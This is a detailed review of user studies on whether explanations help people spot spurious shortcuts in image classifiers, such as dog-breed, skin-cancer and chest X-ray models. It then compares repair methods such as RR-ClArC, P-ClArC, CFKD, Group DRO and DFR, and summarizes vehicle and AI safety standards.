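In the user test, 200 participants imagined deciding whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use and rated it from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

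| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, uninformed participants rated the faulty model 4. With any of the three explanations they rated it 3, a statistically significant drop in each case. Adebayo and colleagues correctly point out that uninformed participants did not clearly reject the model with any explanation, and that informed participants rejected it only with TCAV, but both statements depend on counting a 3 as a failure to reject the model.

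Comparing these drops with the sound model's ratings shows whether participants could tell the models apart or were only more cautious. Influential training images lowered both models' ratings to 3, so they only made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, uninformed participants rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, and telling people about possible flaws did not widen that gap. With TCAV, it lowered the sound model's rating from 4 to 3 and the faulty model's from 3 to 2. The informed group's "rejection" may therefore partly reflect general suspicion, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether it does.

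A rating is also an indirect way to find out whether someone noticed a flaw. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave the dog-breed classifier a 3 or 4 may likewise have seen the problem and not minded it. They might have been stricter about a model that reads X-rays.

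An earlier experiment in Adebayo's thesis suggests that people look at a model's predictions instead of the explanation. Fifty-four participants, most with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw its predictions with one of three kinds of heatmap. They readily rejected models with random weights or random training labels, which were right only about 10% of the time, and mostly cited wrong predictions as the reason. Another model was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. It scored 99.1% on test pictures with the same backgrounds, compared with 91.0% for a sound model on ordinary pictures. Participants' ratings of this model varied widely. It made almost no mistakes, so its predictions gave them no reason to object. The experiment had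 no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped.

### Working out a model's rule

People do better when their task is to work out how a model behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to separate huskies from wolves using pictures whose backgrounds indicated which animal was shown. Online participants studied example pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for new pictures without seeing any explanation. While studying, one group saw heatmaps, another saw none, and a third saw sham heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the model.

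By the third and last session, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the model's answer correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had studied without heatmaps and 61.4% for those who had studied sham ones. The sham heatmaps didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from just having a colorful overlay. Each group had about 30 people.

The benefit depended on the task. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. Over the three sessions, none of the six heatmap methods did better than no explanation. A background of snow or grass is easy to recognize once a heatmap highlights it, but a heatmap helps less when the model relies on a property of the animal itself, such as its color.

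Sixt and colleagues chose a harder kind of flaw for this reason. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They then made color and block shape, which cover the same pixels, correlate with the animal. After watching training videos, 240 people with academic degrees judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Each person saw one of three displays:

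- a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's score, with no explanation
- rows of counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other
- concepts that software had found automatically, with the matching regions highlighted

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Display | All five attributes | Color (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
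|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatic concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The counterfactual images helped people find the color flaw, but their overall advantage over the plain grid was not statistically significant. They also caused false alarms, because the background changed very slightly from one image to the next and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. With the concepts, participants did worse than guessing. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, and became confused when the whole animal was highlighted.

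Many participants also expected a rule without exceptions, although real shortcuts are usually tendencies. One dismissed color because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the color flaw, while others did better by asking whether one kind of animal was blue more often.

### Dermatologists and counterfactual images

The best evidence that experts can find unsuspected features comes from an audit of five skin cancer classifiers, two of them consumer smartphone apps. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each classifier on each of two image collections. Given a photograph, each model produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. The researchers trained the models to change only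 features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier they came from. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so they could report something nobody had thought of. The researchers then counted how often each difference appeared and whether it was associated with the benign or the malignant version.

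Darker pigmentation of the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use, was the most common difference for every classifier. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion. For two classifiers, the benign version tended to have more textured skin. In one case, the app Scanoma wrongly called a harmless lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. The dermatologists also noted pinker skin in up to 42% of the pairs for one classifier. The pink tint often covered the whole image, as it would if the lighting or camera settings had changed.

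The researchers checked this last finding without the generative model by shifting the colors of 20,260 skin images and running the classifiers again. On pinker images, the classifier DeepDerm predicted benign more often and the classifier Scanoma predicted malignant more often, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The researchers could not check most of the other features this way, because there was no reliable way to change skin texture alone, for example.

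DeGrave and colleagues did not have the dermatologists examine ordinary photographs sorted by the classifier's score, so the audit can't show how much the counterfactual images added. The results from Peeky and Stretchy suggest that sorted photographs might have revealed some of the same features. These were real classifiers without a list of known flaws, so nobody knows what the dermatologists missed. The generative model could also change skin tone and lighting together, leaving it unclear which one the classifier was using.

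In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a similar audit on 16 classifiers, each trained to detect one of four signs that dermatologists look for. Their generative model had a setting for each of seven such signs, including an irregular network of pigment. The audit identified the correct sign for all 16 classifiers, and TCAV did so for 11.

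The audit also gave statistically significant results for classifiers trained on scrambled labels, which left them no proper rule to learn. Real melanoma classifiers reacted about four times as strongly to the pigmentation setting as these did, so the size of the reaction was more informative than its significance. The settings also didn't isolate single features. Turning up pigmentation raised the measure of another sign, a blue-white veil, more than the measure of pigmentation itself. The dermatologists' free descriptions could reveal a feature outside the audit's seven fixed settings, but the audit itself could not.

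Developers are more likely to find a flaw they did not expect if they test a longer list of concepts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks concepts by how much a model uses them to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

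### Clinicians and engineers in recent tests

Explanations may not help clinicians notice flaws in a model they use on patients. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73.0% without a model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and the same predictions with image-based explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model.

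Whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them catch mistakes. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, with a median of ten clinicians per study. Clinicians found the explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that directly measured this. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of these found a benefit. Both used explanations designed for that purpose, such as arguments for opposing diagnoses. In another of the six, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of deliberately misclassified cases.

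Few recent tests involve the engineers who would do the debugging. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 online workers to judge written reports on whether a classifier had a gender bias. For *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked a model's concepts as spurious or valid in six sessions. Other studies used experts, but mainly to judge whether edited images looked realistic. Radiologists reviewed chest X-rays for *RoentMod* (2025), and ophthalmologists reviewed retinal images for *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*. Realistic images are useful for an audit, but their realism doesn't show that anyone would find a flaw with them.

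### Why some people found the flaw

The main studies differ in several ways at once, so a comparison can only suggest why some succeeded.

| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200, half had trained a model | Rate a dog classifier | Predictions only | Rating of faulty model fell from 4 to 3 |
| Colin and colleagues | About 30 online workers per group | Predict a model's answers | No heatmaps, sham heatmaps | 84% correct with Grad-CAM, 63% without |
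| Sixt and colleagues | 240 people with degrees | Say which attributes matter | Sorted pictures | Color flaw: 82% with counterfactual images, 59% without |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Two dermatologists | Describe differences between images | Nothing | Found skin texture and pink tint |
| University of Michigan | 457 clinicians | Diagnose patients | Biased predictions only | No significant benefit |

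People don't seem to need to suspect a particular feature to notice a flaw. The dermatologists had no particular feature in mind, and the people studying huskies had to infer the model's rule from examples. Both tasks, however, made them look closely at how the model behaved. The participants who rated a product or diagnosed a patient could finish without doing so. A company could copy the more successful design by asking reviewers to describe what a model responds to before asking whether it is ready for release.

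The flaw also has to be visible in the explanation. A heatmap can highlight the snow behind a wolf, but a pink tint or a blurred background has no single location to highlight. Counterfactual images can show a change of tint because the reviewer sees two versions side by side. None of these studies tested whether counterfactual images would also reveal the blur that heatmaps and TCAV failed to reveal.

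Expert knowledge can make a flaw harder to notice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the husky experiment, points out that someone who relies only on what they already know about the animals will predict the biased model's outputs poorly. Similarly, the dog-breed testers knew the right breeds, so they checked the model's answers, but checking answers does not reveal a shortcut that produces correct ones.

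Finally, it helps to see many images at once. A sorted grid of 50 animals lets a person compare how common blue is at each end, which a single blue Peeky cannot show. The developers of SpRAy likewise overlooked the blue padding around aeroplanes in individual heatmaps until they clustered them. But in pilot tests for *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users who saw identical groups of misclassified images reached different conclusions about the model. It therefore makes sense to have at least two people describe each group independently, as the dermatologists did.

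## How is a flaw removed once it is found, and does the repair work?

A developer who has confirmed that a model relies on a hospital tag can either change the training images and retrain the model, or change the model directly. The goal is to stop the model from using the tag without reducing its ability to recognize the disease.

### Changing the training images

The table shows what different repairs would do to the invented hospital's 1,000 X-rays.

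| Repair | Diseased, with tag | Diseased, no tag | Healthy, with tag | Healthy, no tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Remove every tagged image | 0 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 500 |
| Cut all groups to the smallest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Paste the tag onto 400 healthy images | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Collect 800 new images | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 1,800 |

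All four repairs break the link between tag and disease, but each has a drawback. Removing the tagged images leaves training data with nine healthy patients for every diseased one and no examples of tags. Tags could then cause errors in the new model, as unfamiliar watermarks did in the cat and dog models.

Cutting the groups to equal size throws away 80% of the images. The developer could instead keep them all and count each image in the small groups nine times. The training data would still contain only 50 diseased patients without a tag, and the model might memorize them.

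Editing images to correct for a printed tag takes little work, but it can create a new shortcut. If the developer paints over the tags, 90% of the diseased images have a painted corner, and the model can use the paint instead. The developer therefore has to paint over the same corner in every image. Pasting in tags can create a similar shortcut if they look different from the printed ones, because the pasted tags appear only in images of healthy patients.

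Collecting more images is slower, but it adds new patients as well as balancing the dataset. The HUDD experiments showed that extra images can help substantially, even when developers choose them at random.

Pahde and colleagues note that all these repairs need the full training set and a new training run, which may take too many resources to repeat each time a flaw is found. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) add in *Reactive Model Correction* that cleaning a dataset takes a lot of manual work and can introduce new biases. Both teams therefore focus on repairing the model.

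### Penalizing the shortcut

One way to repair a model is to train it a little longer with a penalty for using the spurious feature:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is too low, the model keeps its shortcut, and if it is too high, the model may unlearn valid features too.

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) applies the penalty to pixels. The developer supplies a mask m for each image, which is 1 on the pixels of the tag and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

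Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂ log p / ∂xᵢ)²,

where p is the probability that the model gives the class. It is zero if slight changes to the tag's pixels don't affect the prediction. RRR can't deal with a change in brightness or color, which has no outline to draw. Like a plain gradient heatmap, it can also miss a tag that has already made the model certain.

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation) applies the same idea to a concept vector v. It penalizes the model if its class score S changes when the internal activations a move along that vector:

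penalty = (∇ₐS · v)².

Suppose S is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of S is (1, 2), so the penalty, which is the squared dot product of the two vectors, is (0.6 + 1.6)² = 4.84. If training changes the weights to (1, −0.75), the penalty falls to zero, and the model can still use unit 1. The developer needs to know which images contain the feature, but not where it appears in them. The developer can also limit the penalty to certain classes.

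The TCAV score is also calculated from the sign of the value in brackets, so a better score after this repair mainly shows that training reduced the penalty.

### Projecting the concept out

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) can work without any further training. It adds a step inside the network that resets every image's activation along the concept vector to the average for images without the feature:

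a′ = a − v [v · (a − z)],

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the images without the feature.

For example, a tagged X-ray with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). If images without a tag score 0 on average, the repair subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The later layers can then no longer use this direction to detect the tag. If images without a tag scored 0.5 on average, the repair would subtract only 1.5 times the vector and leave (1.1, −0.2).

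The projection also changes images without a tag. Suppose unit 1 responds to shadows on the lung, and an untagged X-ray with a strong shadow has activation (2, 0). Its score along the vector is 1.2, so the projection turns it into (1.28, −0.96), which removes more than a third of the lung evidence. Bareeva and colleagues call this collateral damage. It happens because real concept vectors overlap with other features the network represents, instead of being at right angles to them. In a skin cancer network, for example, clean images of pale skin or white patches scored high on the vector for light reflections.

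Reactive P-ClArC applies the projection only when the image scores high enough on the concept vector, or when the network predicts a class that the feature accompanied in training, depending on the condition chosen. The second condition is useful when a feature is spurious for only one class. For example, stripes may be a shortcut for "horse" because of the striped hurdles in riding pictures, but they are good evidence for "zebra".

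### Results on clean and altered medical images

Pahde and colleagues tried these repairs on the networks in which they had planted shortcuts. They tested each repaired network on clean images, and again after adding the spurious feature to every test image. These are the accuracies for a ResNet50:

| Repair | Skin, clean | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, clean | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-ray, clean | Chest X-ray, brightened |
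|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| RRR | 84% | 51% | 97% | 82% | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap between clean and altered images for the timestamp and the brightness, but not for the black circle. P-ClArC corrected the timestamp shortcut but lowered accuracy on clean digestive-tract images (HyperKvasir) by 14 points, a loss that its reactive version avoided. In another network, VGG16, P-ClArC cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%.

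The best repair depended on the network. In VGG16, RRR raised accuracy on images with the black circle from 25% to 73%, compared with 64% for RR-ClArC. RRR did almost as well when software produced the masks from concept heatmaps, so developers may not need to draw masks by hand.

The repairs were much less successful on a vision transformer. With the timestamp on every image, its accuracy was 42% both before and after RR-ClArC, and only RRR raised it noticeably, to 54%. Yet RR-ClArC had reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity along the concept vector to zero. The transformer evidently still detected the timestamp in a way that the vector didn't capture, and this showed up only in tests on the altered images.

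These tests were favorable to the repairs because the researchers had inserted the features and knew exactly which images contained them. Members of the team had also developed all three ClArC methods.

### When the reactive version misses an image

Reactive P-ClArC can help only if it detects the images that need correcting. Bareeva and colleagues tested it on skin images by correcting for band-aids, skin markers and reflections together. The reactive version in the table corrected only images that had both a suspicious feature and a matching predicted class.

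| Network | Clean: no repair | Clean: P-ClArC | Clean: reactive | Reflection added: no repair | Reflection added: P-ClArC | Reflection added: reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

The reactive version preserved accuracy on clean images, but in ResNet18 it barely improved accuracy on images with a reflection. In VGG16, it achieved only a fifth of P-ClArC's improvement. Conditioning only on the predicted class worked better in VGG16, raising accuracy to 47.7% on images with a reflection and leaving it at 78.2% on clean ones. A developer who checks only clean images could easily miss that a repair has no effect.

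Damage grows with the number of features the developer removes. In a test on ten classes of cartoon birds, using P-ClArC to remove the features for ten background objects from a ResNet18 cut its accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing. The reactive version of P-ClArC kept accuracy at 93.3%.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs a model by creating the training images it lacks. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a loop of four steps:

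1. A generative model produces counterfactual images that flip the classifier's prediction.
2. A teacher, such as a radiologist, judges whether the true class has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, the counterfactual image joins the training data with the original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the loop if necessary.

Suppose the generative model removes the tag from a diseased patient's X-ray, and the classifier's prediction changes to "healthy". The radiologist sees that the lung is still diseased, so the edited image becomes a new example of a diseased patient without a tag, and the hospital has too few of those. If the generative model had removed the signs of disease instead, the radiologist would agree that the patient looked healthy, and the developer would discard the image.

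CFKD doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature or label the groups in advance. It can also work when the feature, such as a tag, appears in every diseased image and no healthy one, whereas RR-ClArC and P-ClArC need at least one class that contains images both with and without the feature.

The developer decides when to stop by calculating feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactual images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A higher share suggests that the classifier now relies on the same features as the teacher, provided the teacher is right and the images are clear enough to judge.

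### Repairs that use no explanation

Two established methods need only group labels. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) tries to minimize the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss:

minimize maxᵍ L(g),

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups and gives more weight to those that have had high losses. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images before setting the weights, where C is a constant. A group of 8 then gets seven times the addition of a group of 392. A large network can still reach zero loss on a small group by memorizing it, so Group DRO also needs strong limits on the size of the weights.

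Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect the disease as well as the tag, and that the last layer just gives the tag too much weight. The balanced set should consist of images the network has not trained on.

### A test with very few counterexamples

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR under conditions that are common in medicine, with few images and a strong shortcut. They used five datasets:

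| Dataset | What the network had to recognize | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue or not | Color cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

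Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images, and the two groups that broke the pattern had only eight training images and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature but only 2% of the other did, so only one group was this small. Follicles had 1,507 images and a weaker, naturally occurring correlation between the feature and the class.

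The starting networks, all ResNet18s, looked fine in validation. On the symmetric cancer images, one reached 99.0% accuracy in validation but only 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. The table gives the average group accuracy after each repair, which is the mean accuracy across the four groups. For these results, all methods except CFKD had correct group labels.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
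|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
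| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, and the three methods based on explanations had the highest means. Their lead came mostly from the squares and the celebrity photographs. Across the three medical cases, the means ranged only from 75.9 for DFR to 79.3 for CFKD.

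Worst-group accuracy, which matters more for safety, gives a different order on the medical images:

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean of all nine cases | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

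CFKD still has the highest mean over all nine cases, but on the asymmetric cancer images it lowered performance on the worst group. Group DRO, which uses no explanations, did best on those images by a wide margin. Delzer and Bender could not determine why CFKD failed, because judging whether its edited tissue images were realistic requires expertise in histopathology. A hospital using CFKD would need that expertise to diagnose such a failure.

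### Why the explanation-based repairs did better

The smallest group had eight images, so DFR had a balanced set of only 32. The networks had already trained on these images and usually classified all of them correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. Follicles was the exception, with 93 images per group, and there DFR raised the average group accuracy by ten points. Group DRO had a similar problem, because the researchers applied it to networks that had already finished training, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

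The ClArC methods use the eight images mainly to find a concept vector, which they can then apply to every image. CFKD adds new images to the small groups, which is probably why it was the only method to improve the blond-hair networks substantially. Gender shows in many small details of a face, and eight photographs can't cover them all.

The comparison also favored CFKD because its teacher was another network, trained on a version of the data without the shortcut. The researchers used a network because they generated four counterfactual images for each training and validation image, or 4,000 per 1,000-image dataset, which was too many for a person to judge. CFKD therefore benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other methods did not have. DFR, which is meant to use separate balanced data, was given only the original training images. A human expert acting as the teacher would also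 sometimes be wrong.

Bender leads the development of CFKD, and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper on it. They report its failures, but no team without a stake in any of the methods has repeated the comparison. CFKD also took the longest to run. Fine-tuning with P-ClArC usually took a minute or two, and even the slowest Group DRO run took less than two hours.

### When SpRAy has to supply the group labels

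All the methods except CFKD need group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They could not get usable labels in four of the nine cases, including both versions of the blond-hair data. The table shows the average group accuracy for the other five, first with correct labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
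|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

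With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC left the follicle network less accurate than before the repair (68.8 versus 72.5).

SpRAy labeled the squares almost perfectly because background brightness is simple and easy to see. It did much worse on the faces with watermarks. It put 30 faces in a group that should have had 10, and only a fifth of the 30 belonged there. Ten varied faces may not have enough in common to form a cluster alongside 490 others.

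A rare accidental feature can also stand out more than the one the developer is looking for. On the symmetric cancer data, SpRAy grouped a few images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only in images of healthy tissue. On the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background color. These features may have been additional shortcuts, but the resulting labels were useless for repairing the shortcut the developer was looking for.

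SpRAy also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They had to try many settings and network layers, and they already knew which feature they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

### Choosing settings on two images

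Developers have to choose settings for a repair, such as the network layer and λ. In the tests by Pahde and colleagues, the best λ for RR-ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 × 10¹², depending on the network and the data. Developers normally try many settings and keep the one with the best validation result. But when the validation images also contain the shortcut, a successful repair may lower accuracy on them.

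Average group accuracy is a better guide in principle, but if a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poorly repaired model that gets 30% of such images right in general has a 9% chance of getting both right. If the developer tries 50 such models and their results are independent, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.91⁵⁰) that at least one gets both right. That model may then look like the best repair.

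In Delzer and Bender's experiments on the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC worked best at layer 6, but layer 1 scored best on the validation images. Even on Follicles, which had more validation images, they chose a concept vector that gave a test accuracy of 76.6%, although a pattern-based vector would have given 81.1%. Poor choices of settings hurt RR-ClArC most, because it had the most settings and small changes to them could alter the result drastically. This probably explains why it did better on the symmetric squares with SpRAy's labels than with the nearly identical correct ones. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so their results depended less on a lucky choice.

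CFKD used feedback accuracy instead, which requires no group labels but relies on the teacher. For the other methods, a developer could move some of the rare images from training to validation, but there are only ten, so this would make the repair harder.

### Does the model switch to another shortcut?

Further training rewards a model for predicting the label, whatever feature it uses. If the hospital's tagged scanner also produces slightly darker images, a model that can no longer use the tag may rely more on the darkness. P-ClArC without further training can't teach a model a new shortcut, but it leaves in place any others the model already has.

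Neither Pahde and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender tested for this. They measured reliance only on the feature they were trying to remove, even though the skin images also contained rulers and band-aids.

The most direct evidence comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023), which found that reducing one shortcut can amplify others. Bareeva and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to be careful with retraining. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, also cites it and lists how several shortcuts interact as an open problem.

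*MiMu* (2025) gives indirect support. Researchers trained image classifiers with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. In testing, the models with only the background shortcut did worst, those with only the watermark did best, and those with both fell in between, apparently because the watermark made them rely less on the background. If so, removing only the watermark from a dataset with both shortcuts could make a model worse, but the experiment didn't test a repair.

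Developers can also miss a second shortcut if they test it alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes bird pictures in which both the background and a watermark are shortcuts. A faint watermark had little effect by itself, but when it acted together with the background, the model lost about nine more points of accuracy than it did from the background alone.

Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD can handle several shortcuts at once because it generates counterfactual images that each change a different feature. To test any repair, the developer can paste other suspected features, such as rulers or band-aids, into the test images and compare how much the predictions change before and after the repair. This test doesn't cover features that nobody suspects, so Pahde and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on the repaired model.

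## What do safety standards and regulators require of explanations?

After repairing a model, a developer may still have to convince a customer, a certification body or a regulator that it is safe. The developer must obey the law, but most standards and guidance are voluntary. A standard becomes mandatory if a law requires manufacturers to follow it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) calls obeying a law "compliance" and choosing to follow a standard "conformance".

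| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Unsafe behavior of road vehicles without a malfunction | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification |
| AMLAS (2021) | Machine-learning components in any field | Guidance |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance |
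| FDA guidance | Medical devices in the US | Recommendations |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | AI systems in the EU | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera or a software bug. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for each component, then test the components and finally the whole vehicle against them. The standard does not cover machine learning, so it offers little help with flawed training data.

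ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously without a malfunction. A driver-monitoring camera that misreads fully turned heads is a typical case, because the network is running as trained. The standard requires engineers to identify the conditions that trigger such behavior and the weaknesses behind it. Error clusters from a tool like HUDD can suggest candidates for both.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to AI. It describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition, such as a turned head, exposes a weakness in the model. The model then produces a wrong output, and the error spreads through the rest of the system until the warning fails to sound. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) identifies the clauses that matter for explanations. They require the safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in this chain, and developers to look for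 gaps in their datasets. The specification lists completeness and representativeness among the properties of a dataset.

An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. The specification also lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks (diagrams of cause and effect) as possible techniques. But as Priyadershi and colleagues point out, these standards specify the required outcome and leave the method to the engineer, so a manufacturer can follow them without producing heatmaps.

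### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process from the University of York. It uses "shall" for required steps and puts advice in notes and examples. Because the document is guidance, even the required steps are binding only on those who choose to follow it.

Developers who follow AMLAS write requirements for four properties of their data:

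- **Relevance:** the images match the setting in which the model will work. In one example, X-rays must be representative of the machine types that UK hospitals use, which keeps out artifacts from other machines.
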